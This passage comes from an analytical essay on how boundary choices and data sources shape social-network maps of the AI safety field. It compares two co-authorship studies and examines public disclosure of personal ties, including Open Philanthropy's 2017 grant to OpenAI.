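| X and Y | 3.5 of 6 | 0.58 |
| Nobody | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.5 of 6 | 0.25 |

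Adding even a professor with no ties halves F's betweenness score. People without ties lower everyone's betweenness by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, but adding people with ties can change it completely.

If the mapmaker had found P and missed F, the map would show the professor as the sole hub. This could easily happen, because a mapmaker working from grant records will find funders and one working from university websites will find professors. A writer could use either map to support an article claiming that one person connects the field.

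In a network of hundreds, one extra person will rarely have such a large effect, but leaving out all the academics might. In the Madrid experiment, betweenness scores looked similar across the three surveys. That is reassuring for researchers who compare averages over many networks, but less so for someone who wants to name the most central person on a single map, because González-Casado and colleagues did not track how any one person's score changed as the boundary moved.

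### Why the starting person comes out central

An ego network puts its starting person in the middle, however unimportant that person is. Freeman measured centrality by closeness (how few steps a node is from everyone else) as well as by degree and betweenness. The starting person has a direct tie to everyone else in the network, so nobody can have more ties or be closer to the rest.

No contact can have higher betweenness than the starting person either, though a contact can match it. If two contacts have no direct tie, the shortest route between them takes two steps, and one such route always runs through the starting person. Another contact who knows both people provides a second route and gets the same credit. If two contacts have a direct tie, nobody gets credit for that pair.

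*Ego Network Metrics* gives "centered graph" as another name for a map of this kind. That name would be a useful warning to readers that the map is built around one person. The problem also arises in serious work, including the Wegman report, a 2006 critique of climate research for the US Congress that mapped one scientist's co-authors.

Including the starting person also makes a small map look dense. Suppose someone has five contacts who have never met one another. Their ego network has five ties out of 15 possible pairs, a density of 0.33. That is higher than the 0.30 among the invented EA staff, who do know one another. González-Casado and colleagues left each volunteer out of their own network, and doing the same here lowers the density to zero.

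Some mapmakers also add the contacts' contacts, although Marin and Wellman note that most ego network studies stop after the first step. The starting person is then not always the most central. If a student's only contact is a supervisor who knows ten other people, the supervisor will be the most central. But the map still includes only people within two steps of the student, and it shows only some of the ties of people at its outer edge.

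In the invented community, suppose a mapmaker starts with all 20 EA staff and adds everyone who has a tie to any of them. The map will include at most eight of the 40 academics, because there are only eight ties between EA staff and academics. If the lab staff's 40 ties to academics are spread evenly across the academics, only about eight of those ties will appear. EA staff and lab staff would then look about equally close to academia, although lab staff have five times as many ties to it.

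### Measures that depend less on the boundary

It is safest to report density separately for each group and each pair of groups. The density is 0.30 among EA staff and 0.10 between EA staff and lab staff, whether or not the map includes academics. These figures are also much more informative than an overall density of 0.07. They show three close-knit groups with looser ties between them, and academics linked to the rest of the field mostly through the labs.

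Comparing density between groups still requires some care because the groups differ in size. Density is six times as high among EA staff as among academics, but the average EA staff member has only about three times as many ties within the group (5.7, against just under two for academics). The rest of the difference in density is due to there being twice as many academics. Reporting the average number of ties alongside each density lets readers see this.

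Widening the boundary makes homophily, the tendency to form ties within one's own group, harder to interpret. A wider map gives people more outsiders to have ties with, so the share of ties within groups can fall even if the community is no less divided. On the map of EA staff and rationalists, 74% of ties stay within a group, compared with 49% if ties fell at random. On the map of all four groups, 57% do, compared with 27% at random. Relative to chance, homophily is therefore stronger on the larger map, at 2.1 times the random level compared with 1.5 times on the smaller one.

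A person's degree is fairly stable, because it changes only if the mapmaker adds or removes someone tied to that person. F has three ties with or without the professor. Freeman also defined a version that divides degree by the number of other people on the map, and adding the professor lowers F's score on that version from 3/3 to 3/4. The plain count is better for tracking one person across several boundaries.

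Measured mean degree can still be much too low if the missing person is well connected. In a seven-person example in *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2008), removing one person who has four of the 11 ties lowers mean degree by about a quarter, from 3.1 to 2.3. In AI safety, this person might be a senior researcher who has moved into government and no longer appears on any list of safety organisations.

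Overall density and betweenness are the measures most sensitive to the choice of boundary. Still, Kossinets cites a 1991 paper on criminal networks that called density almost meaningless when a group's boundary is unclear but considered betweenness probably the most useful measure. Relying on betweenness may be reasonable for the police, who can investigate a suspected go-between and drop the idea if it is wrong. A published map naming the person who supposedly holds the AI safety community together gets no such follow-up, so it needs better evidence before publication.

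### When a narrow boundary is right

A wide boundary isn't always better. Borgatti and Halgin give the example of a study testing whether people who are central to communication inside an organisation do better work. Such a study can leave out everyone who works elsewhere without claiming that outside ties don't exist or don't matter.

The same reasoning applies to a charity that wants to know whether the five members of its grants committee are independent of one another. It has only ten pairs to check, and adding 1,000 other people would make the density figure useless.

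Explaining how members of a group behave can require a map that extends beyond the group. Kossinets discusses a study of romantic relationships at a large urban high school, in which more than half of the relationships that pupils reported over 18 months were with people who did not attend the school. A map of the school alone would be fine for describing who dates whom within it, but much less reliable for explaining the pupils' dating habits, which their partners elsewhere may also have shaped. The same problem arises with AI safety staff who spend much of their time working with machine learning researchers outside the field.

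Narrow maps are also easier to complete. A group of 20 has 190 possible ties to check, while a group of 100 has 4,950. In the Madrid survey, anyone who named 30 acquaintances had to answer 435 questions about who knew whom. If a mapmaker has time to ask about only a few hundred pairs, a thorough map of one organisation may be more useful than a patchy map of the whole field, as long as the conclusions are only about that organisation.

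A small selection can sometimes stand in for the whole network. Pažitka and Wójcik (2020), in *The network boundary specification problem in the global and world city research*, mapped the ties that 2,192 securities firms create between cities, building separate networks from the firms' office locations, ownership of subsidiaries and joint deals. When they picked the largest firms first, they needed only 4%, 10% and 25% of the firms, respectively, to get city centrality scores very close to those from the full networks. When they picked firms at random, they needed 55%, 100% and 90%.

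The largest firms worked so well because they created most of the ties, while many small firms had a single office and few partners. A map of the largest AI safety organisations might therefore compare San Francisco with London reasonably well, if those organisations account for most of the ties between cities. It would be much less reliable for identifying which individuals are central. A city's score adds up the ties of many firms, so leaving out a small one makes little difference, but leaving out one professor raised the funder's score from 0.25 to 1.0.

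## Two co-authorship maps and what their selections did

Two studies have mapped AI safety by co-authorship and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *What holds AI safety together?*, posted in 2026, Anna Thieser and a fellow PhD student describe a "trading zone" in which universities, companies and nonprofits work together without merging. Roytburg and Miller describe a "deeply insular" structure in which researchers mostly stay within their own community. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which papers each pair collected and which groups they compared.

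| | *What holds AI safety together?* | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 200, chosen by hand | 6,442, filtered from 102,329 |
| Years | 2015–2025 | 2020–2025 |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | Included | Excluded |
| Authors found | 1,815 | 20,690 |
| Authors on the map | 1,815 | 4,564 |
| Distinct authors per paper | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Groups compared | Types of institution | Safety and ethics researchers |

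### Two hundred papers chosen by hand

The students wanted to capture what people in the field consider its canon. They began with landmark papers, then looked for more on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a more selective offshoot of LessWrong), and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, recommendations from a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook.

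This method makes a connected map likely, because searching for a prominent researcher turns up papers with an author in common, and that author links all their other authors. So it is not very surprising that over 95% of the authors form a single component.

The figure isn't unusual for science either. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports giant components containing 93% of authors in a biomedical database, 85% in a physics database, and 57% in a computer science database with poor coverage. *The strength of strong ties in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) reports 94% for authors in a collection of physics journals. Biomedicine as a whole isn't a tightly knit group, so a large giant component doesn't show that a field is one.

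The students also drew a map of the 363 institutions where the authors worked. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the tie between the two gets a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). A ten-author paper split five and five gives a weight of 3.3, while a nine-to-one split gives 2.3. Elite universities outranked Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind on this map, and the students took this to mean that the companies' research is more insular.

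That reading is reasonable because a paper written entirely inside one company creates no ties on the map of institutions. A paper by 30 people at Anthropic, for example, would add 435 ties to the map of authors.

But the missing in-house work also makes the students' assortativity figure of 0.087 harder to interpret. Assortativity usually measures how far ties join nodes of the same kind, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that every tie does so. The students don't name the trait they used, but it seems to be the type of institution. They treat the low figure as support for the idea that collaboration between institutions holds the field together.

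The figure shows that when institutions collaborate, they aren't much more likely to choose partners of their own type. It can't show how much research companies and universities do together, because the institutional map leaves out papers people write with colleagues at their own institution. On the map of authors, which includes those papers, academics and company staff form distinct clusters.

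It is also unclear whether AI safety is special in this respect. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints in general from 2021 to 2025. They divided the share of papers with both academic and industry authors by the share they would expect if authors had teamed up at random. The ratio was well below 1 in every major subfield they examined.

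Random teams are a demanding comparison, though. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, a five-author paper would have a 67% chance of including both. People mostly write with colleagues at their own workplace, so almost any field would have fewer mixed papers than random teams would produce. The safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind may be no more insular than other company researchers. The students have said they want a comparison case, and originally considered another area of computer science or another emerging technology. A commenter suggested research on making AI more capable.

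### The missing fellowship papers

The most useful objection to the students' map came from a commenter who thought 200 papers was too few. MATS, the fellowship for new safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185. The commenter guessed that adding those and the papers of similar programmes and research groups would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellowships also draw mentors from other institutions, which might help explain why universities looked so central.

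Suppose a doctoral student spends a few months at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic, and the two write a paper. If the student lists only the university, the map gains a tie between the university and Anthropic. If the student lists only MATS, the tie is between MATS and Anthropic. The same work therefore makes either the university or MATS look more central, depending on what the student types under their name. Leaving the paper out makes Anthropic look more insular in both cases. (If the mentor appears only in the acknowledgements, co-authorship data won't show the tie at all.)

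The students accepted that this was a real possibility. They said that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliations, which would credit universities with work done close to industry, and that they would check how often this happens.

A separate count of safety papers at three large machine learning conferences, published in 2026, suggests that the choice matters a lot. MATS led the most papers, with 48, and Google DeepMind led 42. When any author's affiliation counted, DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers evidently join many papers that other organisations lead. Counting only conference papers probably overstates this, since companies publish some in-house work only on their own websites.

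Other commenters wanted a larger and less selective set of papers, or one based on citations. About 5,000 papers cite one paper in the students' collection, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The students agreed that a larger set would be an important check and planned to try one eventually. They had considered selecting papers by fixed criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. They avoided citations because a citation can be hostile, while co-authors have at least agreed to put their names on the same paper.

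The students kept a feedback form open for a month and promised a follow-up with revised maps. All the figures above come from their original version.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller used the kind of fixed criteria the students had avoided. They collected papers from twelve conferences and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| All papers from the twelve conferences | 102,329 papers |
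| Keep papers that match at least one of 216 keywords | 11,831 papers |
| Keep those whose main topic a language model judges to be AI safety or ethics | 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors |
| Keep authors with at least two of these papers | 4,564 authors |

The list had 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Some are specific, such as "shutdown problem" and "predictive policing". Others, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list, could appear in almost any paper. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

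The language model was meant to remove these false matches, and it seems to have done so well. Roytburg and Miller had two people check 120 of its decisions, which matched theirs at rates of 0.91 and 0.94. But they checked only whether a paper belonged in the collection. The safety or ethics label still came from counting keywords. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one with only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and one with both was "mixed". A fairness paper that mentions "validation" could therefore count as mixed.

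#### Leaving out preprints

Roytburg and Miller gave three reasons for excluding preprints. Preprints lack peer review, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and searching all of them would be feasible only by following links from known authors, which would distort the network. The third reason is good, because a network built by following links will look connected. The double counting seems fixable by matching titles and authors.

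The exclusion affects safety much more than ethics. AI ethics has two established conferences, which supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. The nearest equivalent in Roytburg and Miller's collection, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112 papers.

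Many safety researchers also avoid conferences by choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the head of one safety organisation complaining that even the fastest conferences take about three months. It also reports that non-academic safety researchers told a Montreal professor they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues partly because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

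Conference papers therefore show ethics researchers publishing in their own field's venues, but show safety researchers mainly when they publish in mainstream ones. The safety researchers missing from the map may well have the fewest ties to ethics researchers. If so, including them would make the divide look wider.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected papers differently when they compared the topics of safety and ethics research. They took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 more, mainly from the websites of 35 labs and other groups. This brings in work from companies and nonprofits, but it depends on knowing which groups to look at. They acknowledge that this could bias the selection.

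#### Dropping authors with one paper

The two-paper minimum removed 78% of the authors, and it didn't remove them evenly.

| | All authors | Authors with at least two papers | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 9,634 | 1,233 | 87% |
| Pure ethics | 7,264 | 1,003 | 86% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 39% |

Mixed authors rose from 18% of the total to 51% because an author counts as pure only if all their papers match the same list. Each additional paper is another chance to match the other list, so the mixed label partly measures how much a person publishes.

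Roytburg and Miller dropped one-paper authors because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse, and because their homophily figures would have depended on how many such authors each field had. Those reasons are sensible, but a writer could use the same data to report that either 18% or 51% of authors work across both fields, and 51% hardly suggests a schism.

### What the 83.1% measures

Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors, and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is not a mistake, even though it is higher than both group figures.

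A tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups, but it counts only once in the overall figure. The reported percentages imply that out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each:

- **Safety:** 47 of the 64 ties that involve a safety author, or 73%.
- **Ethics:** 36 of the 53 ties that involve an ethics author, or 68%.
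- **Overall:** 83 of all 100 ties, or 83%.

When two groups have some ties inside each and some between them, the overall figure is always higher than either group's own figure. This is true even of the levels expected by chance. If two equally well-connected groups formed ties at random, the overall figure would be 50% and each group's own figure would be 33%.

This arithmetic has no category for mixed authors, who are more than half of the people on the map. Roytburg and Miller give these three percentages for ten versions of their networks, some of authors and some of papers. In all ten, the overall percentage can be calculated from the two group percentages to within rounding, which would be very unlikely if mixed authors were counted as a third category. They must have been either left out or assigned to a side, but Roytburg and Miller don't say which.

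Leaving them out can't be the answer if the labels work as described. A pure safety author has no papers with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword. Every paper in the collection has at least one of these keywords, so the two can't have written any of them together. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100%, however much the two communities collaborated.

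Roytburg and Miller most likely put each mixed author on whichever side their keywords favoured. If so, the 83.1% is the share of ties between authors who lean the same way, rather than between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as the paper describes them.

Based on the implied ties, the level expected by chance is about 51%, so the divide is probably real, although labelling authors by their shared papers raises the observed figure by an unknown amount.

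### How much depends on a few authors

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small elite is the main connection between the safety and ethics fields. The 1% of authors with the most ties lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller call this a "hub-and-spoke" model.

Their own null model weakens much of this finding. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left every tie in place, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many ties and so lie on many paths between any two sets of authors. Only about five percentage points depend on who belongs to which field, a small but statistically significant difference.

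| | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Co-authorship is more concentrated in the real network than in the rewired one, where each author keeps the same number of ties, so the number of ties alone does not fully explain the concentration. This finding describes the whole network, not the gap between the two fields.

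The last row of the table contradicts Roytburg and Miller's reason for calling the connection fragile, which is that removing the best-connected authors cuts these figures much faster than in the null models. The top 5%'s share falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. They also cite the top 1%'s share, which drops to zero once 100 authors are removed, but it does so in both null models too. This is presumably because the top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing the top 100 removes all of them.

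The evidence on distance is better, though still mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can, so ethics researchers are harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers. If a low figure means that two groups are separate, then ethics isn't a single group either. That would make sense, since the ethics keywords cover hate speech, copyright and facial recognition, and people who study these may have little reason to write together.

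At seven steps, the gap between the safety–ethics figure and the average within the two fields is one percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

### What one large paper can do

A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 ties. How far it outweighs a three-author paper depends on the formula used to weight them.

| Weight of each tie on a paper with n authors | Total for 50 authors | Total for 3 authors | Ratio |
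|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,225 | 3 | 408 |
| 1/√(n−1), used by the students | 175 | 2.12 | 82 |
| 1/(n−1), used by Newman | 25 | 1.5 | 17 |

Newman chose his formula because people on large papers often barely know one another. When he ranked physicists by how few steps they were from everyone else, experimentalists always ranked highest because they work in large teams. After he weighted the ties, experimentalists no longer dominated, and a theorist with only three collaborators ranked fifth out of about 8,000 people in one branch of physics.

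Papers with many authors can determine whether a map shows one community or several. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) mapped collaboration among 750 universities using 1.28 million publications from 2014. Counting every tie in full merged nearly all the universities into one big group in which national borders hardly seemed to matter. Applying Newman's weights to the same publications produced clear clusters, mostly by country.

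The cause was 702 publications, each involving more than 20 universities. They made up 0.05% of all publications but created 62% of the ties with full counting, compared with 4% of the total weight under Newman's formula. When Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues removed them and still counted the remaining ties in full, the national clusters reappeared.

The students' map is probably more exposed to this than Roytburg and Miller's, because it has far fewer papers and about nine distinct authors per paper. In an invented example where nobody wrote more than one paper, 200 papers with nine authors each would create 7,200 ties. If ten of the papers had 50 authors each and the other 190 had seven, the number of people would be almost the same, but there would be 16,240 ties, three-quarters of them from those ten papers. With the students' weights, the ten papers' share would still be about half.

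The effect on the institutional map could be just as large. A paper with authors from 20 universities links each university to the other 19, which can raise the eigenvector centrality of all 20. A few such papers could put a group of universities at the top of the ranking. The students could test this by removing the ten largest papers and ranking the institutions again.

Roytburg and Miller don't adjust for the number of authors on a paper, but their two-paper minimum reduces the effect of large papers. If only 20 of a paper's 50 authors have another paper in the collection, the map keeps 190 of that paper's 1,225 ties. A large paper can still affect homophily. In a network of 10,000 ties, 83.1% of them between members of the same group, adding one 50-author paper whose authors all lean towards safety would raise the share to 85%, if all 50 stayed on the map and their ties were new.

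### What a fair comparison would need

The main disagreement comes from the researchers asking different questions. The students asked whether different types of institution work together on AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller asked whether safety researchers work with ethics researchers. A safety researcher at Berkeley who writes with people at DeepMind but never with an ethicist would support both conclusions.

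If assortativity means what it usually does, Roytburg and Miller's percentages convert to a value of about 0.66, compared with the students' 0.087. This doesn't mean that one study found the field seven times as divided as the other did, because Roytburg and Miller grouped authors by topic, not employer, while the students grouped institutions, apparently by type. The students also didn't set out to include ethics researchers, so their map couldn't have shown the divide that Roytburg and Miller found.

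Other differences probably do come from selection. The students' papers have more authors because landmark papers and company reports tend to have large teams. If 95% of authors are in one component, at least 90% of pairs are connected by some path. In Roytburg and Miller's map, only 40% of pairs of safety authors are connected within seven steps. The limit on steps explains part of that gap, but choosing papers by prominent people must also contribute.

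A fair comparison would require running both analyses on the same papers. The collection should include conference papers and preprints by both ethics and safety researchers, with duplicates merged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's published dataset of 3,550 papers could be a starting point, although all of its ethics papers come from two conferences. Anyone could check how many of the students' 200 papers passed Roytburg and Miller's filters, because the version of their paper published in July 2026 links to their code and data.

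The labels also need to be independent of the ties. One way to do this is to label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who had written one joint paper would then keep their separate labels, and the map would show a tie between the fields. Authors with no other papers would need a label from another source, such as their department or their own description of their work.

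The mapmaker would calculate homophily on this network twice, by topic and by type of employer, and repeat both calculations without the papers with the most authors and without authors with only one paper. Collecting data on another field by the same rules would show whether the results are unusual. If safety researchers wrote with ethicists about as often as computer vision researchers do, it would be hard to call them especially insular.

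## Which personal ties public records show and which they miss

The two co-authorship maps don't show marriages, shared houses or friendships, because they only record who has written papers together. On these maps, such relationships are unrecorded ties, meaning real ties that are absent from the public records behind the map. Other public records do show some of them, mostly where a law or a funder treats the tie as a possible conflict of interest.

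Charity tax returns often omit the marriages that would link two organisations on a map. A married couple usually have to report their marriage if they run the same charity, but not if they run separate ones.

The table compares three kinds of record. The last column shows what Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, required its grant investigators to report internally in 2025. Those reports aren't public.

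| Tie | US nonprofit tax return (Form 990) | Filings of a US-listed company | Open Philanthropy's internal lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Between leaders of the same nonprofit, or if it pays a leader's spouse | Between its leaders, or if a leader's spouse has a stake in a large transaction | Yes |
| Unmarried partners | No | Only if they live together and a large transaction is involved | Yes |
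| Siblings | Same as marriage | Same as marriage | Yes |
| Cousins | No | Only between directors and executive officers | Probably, as family |
| Housemates | No | Only if a large transaction is involved, and not if one is the other's tenant | Not named as a category |
| Close friends | No | No | Yes |
| Mentors and informal advisers | Only a few highly paid contractors | Only if they are also relatives or housemates | Mentors, yes |

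### What American nonprofits report

Most larger American nonprofits file a public annual return called Form 990. They must state on it whether any of their officers, directors, trustees or key employees has a family or business relationship with another. If so, they name the people but can describe the tie simply as a "family relationship".

For this purpose, family means spouses, siblings, ancestors, descendants down to great-grandchildren, and the spouses of siblings and descendants. Fiancés, unmarried partners, cousins and housemates don't count. A business relationship can mean that one person employs the other or both are directors of the same company.

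If the director of an AI safety charity marries its treasurer, the charity has to report the marriage on its next return. If the director marries the head of a different charity, neither charity has to report it, because the requirement covers only ties between people within the same organisation.

Schedule L, an attachment to a nonprofit's tax return, covers money that passes between the nonprofit and its insiders or their relatives, such as loans, grants and contracts. A salary of more than $10,000 paid to a director's brother belongs there, but a grant to another charity generally doesn't, even if the brother runs that charity. The return would list the grant elsewhere, so a mapmaker would see the formal tie between the two charities but not the personal one.

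Many organisations on an AI safety map never have to answer these questions:

- **Small nonprofits** that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can send a short electronic notice. Somewhat larger ones can use a shorter return that omits the question about family ties.
- **Private foundations** file a different return, and churches don't have to file one.
- **Companies and most foreign charities** don't file Form 990 at all.
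- **Projects inside a university or another charity** appear only as part of the host's return. Two people who run such a project could be married without either of them appearing on it.

The returns are also filed late. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend that to November. A marriage that matters to a decision in January 2025 might therefore not appear in a return until late 2026.

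### What listed companies report

Companies that sell shares to the American public follow Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Two of its items concern personal ties.

Item 401 requires a company to report family relationships among its directors and executive officers, even if no money changes hands. It covers relationships by blood, marriage or adoption, as far as first cousins.

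Item 404 covers transactions. Cooley's *Certain Relationships And Related Person Transactions*, part of the law firm's guide to writing a prospectus, gives the main conditions for disclosure. The amount must exceed $120,000, and a director, an executive officer, a holder of more than 5% of the stock or a member of their immediate family must have a material interest in the transaction. A company going public must disclose such transactions from the previous three years.

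Immediate family here includes parents, children, siblings, in-laws and anyone else who shares the person's household, except tenants and employees. An unmarried partner at the same address therefore counts. A housemate may count too, but if an executive owns a group house and rents rooms to four friends, the rule may exclude all four as tenants.

A job counts as a transaction, so a company that pays its chief executive's brother $200,000 a year has to disclose his job, though it generally wouldn't if he earned $110,000. The chief executive's best friend could earn $2 million in the same job without the friendship appearing in a filing.

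The rule also depends on rank. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a listed company, but a typical DeepMind safety researcher is neither a director nor an executive officer of Alphabet. If two such researchers married and one then helped to hire the other's sister, Alphabet would not have to tell investors.

Private companies, including most AI start-ups, don't have to file any of this. The thresholds and definitions in both sets of rules can change, so a mapmaker should use the version that applied in the year of the filing.

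### Friendship and unpaid advice

Friendship is the hardest of these ties to find because no tax or securities form has a field for it. It is also the hardest to define, since two people are more likely to disagree about whether they are close friends than about whether they are married.

Advising leaves a record mainly when someone pays for it or wants to acknowledge it. Form 990 lists a nonprofit's five highest-paid contractors if they earn more than $100,000, who could include an adviser. Some organisations name their advisers on their websites, and authors often thank people who commented on a draft. These sources miss informal advice, such as the opinions someone gives a funder over dinner twice a month.

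News reports fill some of the gaps, but unevenly. Journalists have more reason to report a marriage between two people who run a famous company than one between two junior researchers. If a mapmaker adds personal ties from the press, the degree and betweenness of well-known people will rise partly because they are famous. The leaders of Anthropic could appear to have unusually many personal ties for this reason alone, even if couples are just as common at organisations the press doesn't cover.

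### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

One of the most detailed public accounts of personal ties in AI safety takes up two sentences on a funder's website. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published a page about a three-year, $30 million grant it had recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Under the partnership that included the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week.

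Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela. These facts appeared in two sentences near the end of the page.

Open Philanthropy treated some of its ties to OpenAI as an advantage. It expected "some informal relationships" between their staff, and their shared location in San Francisco, to help them communicate. It argued that close involvement with a leading AI developer was one of the best ways to get more safety work done, and named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria.

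Open Philanthropy based that judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers, and also discussed the grant with them. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for the organisation that would receive the money. Open Philanthropy didn't say whose views it had relied on, or whether the two men had stayed out of the discussions.

Other details support the funder's account. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then spoke with several other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups, before recommending the grant. It said the grant was much larger than its others in the field because it thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if advanced AI arrived within about 20 years. That reasoning could have led to the same grant even if the four people had never met.

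Critics in the effective altruism movement later objected that the funder's description of its process gave no indication that Karnofsky or the two advisers had stayed out of the decision. They argued that ties like these erode trust even if the grant was a good one, and that a firm rule against the appearance of favouritism would save outsiders from judging each case. One reader saw no problem, but had assumed that everyone named worked for Open Philanthropy.

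Some critics also pointed out that both Amodeis became vice presidents at OpenAI and later left to co-found Anthropic, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was among Anthropic's first investors. Someone replied that his investment didn't go through Open Philanthropy, so calling it a conflict of interest for the funder was a stretch. The promotions are also weak evidence, since OpenAI could have had many reasons to promote early staff.

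The first objection is stronger because it concerns the decision itself. The usual remedy for a tie like this is recusal, but the page doesn't show whether anyone recused themselves.

### Counting the ties among the four people

Karnofsky, Christiano and the two Amodeis make six pairs. The table shows their ties as of March 2017, adding one kind at a time.

| Kind of tie added | New pairs | Pairs tied so far | Density |
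|---|---|---|---|
| Shared employer | Dario Amodei and Christiano | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Advising | Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Christiano | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Shared house | None | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Engagement | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Kinship | Dario and Daniela Amodei | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy, and the table's advising row counts this as a tie to Karnofsky because he ran the organisation. This is a judgement call, and a stricter mapmaker might tie them only to Open Philanthropy.

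The shared house adds no new pairs because its row comes after the row for advising. If the house came before advising, it would add two pairs and advising would add none, so the zero doesn't mean the house is unimportant.

Sharing a house also strengthens existing ties, which a map with one line per pair can't show. Someone who advises a funder and lives with its director can talk to him every day, while another adviser may speak to him twice a year. A mapmaker can show this difference by recording each kind of tie separately.

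The remaining pair is Christiano and Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that she and Karnofsky lived with her brother Dario while they were engaged. If Christiano was living there at the same time, he and Daniela also have a tie, which completes all six pairs. With only five ties, Karnofsky and Dario each have a betweenness score of 0.17, because each is on one of the two shortest routes between Christiano and Daniela. A sixth tie would bring everyone's score to zero, because every pair would be directly connected.

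A detection rate is the share of real ties that a data source captures. If the five ties in the table are the only real ones, a map based on employers shows one of them, a detection rate of 20%. Adding advising relationships raises the rate to 60%.

These percentages and the density of 0.83 don't apply to the rest of the field. Open Philanthropy named these four people because they had ties that were relevant to the grant, so using them to estimate how closely knit AI safety is would produce an overestimate.

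Density is also the wrong measure of whether a single grant was impartial. Karnofsky ran the funder, so his ties to two people at OpenAI could matter a great deal even if the two organisations shared no other personal ties.

The disclosure adds nothing to a map of organisations unless the map shows the strength or kind of each tie, because the grant already connects Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. A map of organisations alone could show every tie correctly and still miss everything the critics were worried about.

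Board records can also make a personal tie look newer than it is. Karnofsky sat on the board of OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano worked, from 2017 to 2021. A mapmaker who relied on board records would date his connection to them from the grant, and might think the money had created it. The 2017 page shows that he was already living with both of them when the grant was announced.

### Why the disclosures stopped

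Five months later, such a page would probably not have included those two sentences. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* states that since August 2017 the funder has generally not published relationship disclosures. The funder also removed most of the old ones from its website, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding the basic case for a grant.

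Open Philanthropy explained that its view of which information was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. It said it would still publish a disclosure if it thought this would help others learn from its work. It also defended making grants where personal ties exist, saying that its investigators have strong connections in their fields and that excluding everyone they know would mean passing up some of its best opportunities.

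The privacy concern is reasonable. A junior employee may not want every future employer to be able to read online who they were dating in 2016, especially if the grant was small and someone else made the decision. But the change means the public must trust the funder to handle conflicts well. Critics pointed out that a situation like the OpenAI grant could arise again without outsiders learning of it. They also noted that some other foundations required staff with a conflict to withdraw from the decision, while Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy only had decision-makers take the relationship into account.

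The remaining disclosures are a poor sample of personal ties. The funder kept some because people were already discussing them, so they over-represent well-known people and controversial grants. The number of disclosures per year would also fall sharply after 2017 even if the grantmakers had as many personal ties as before.

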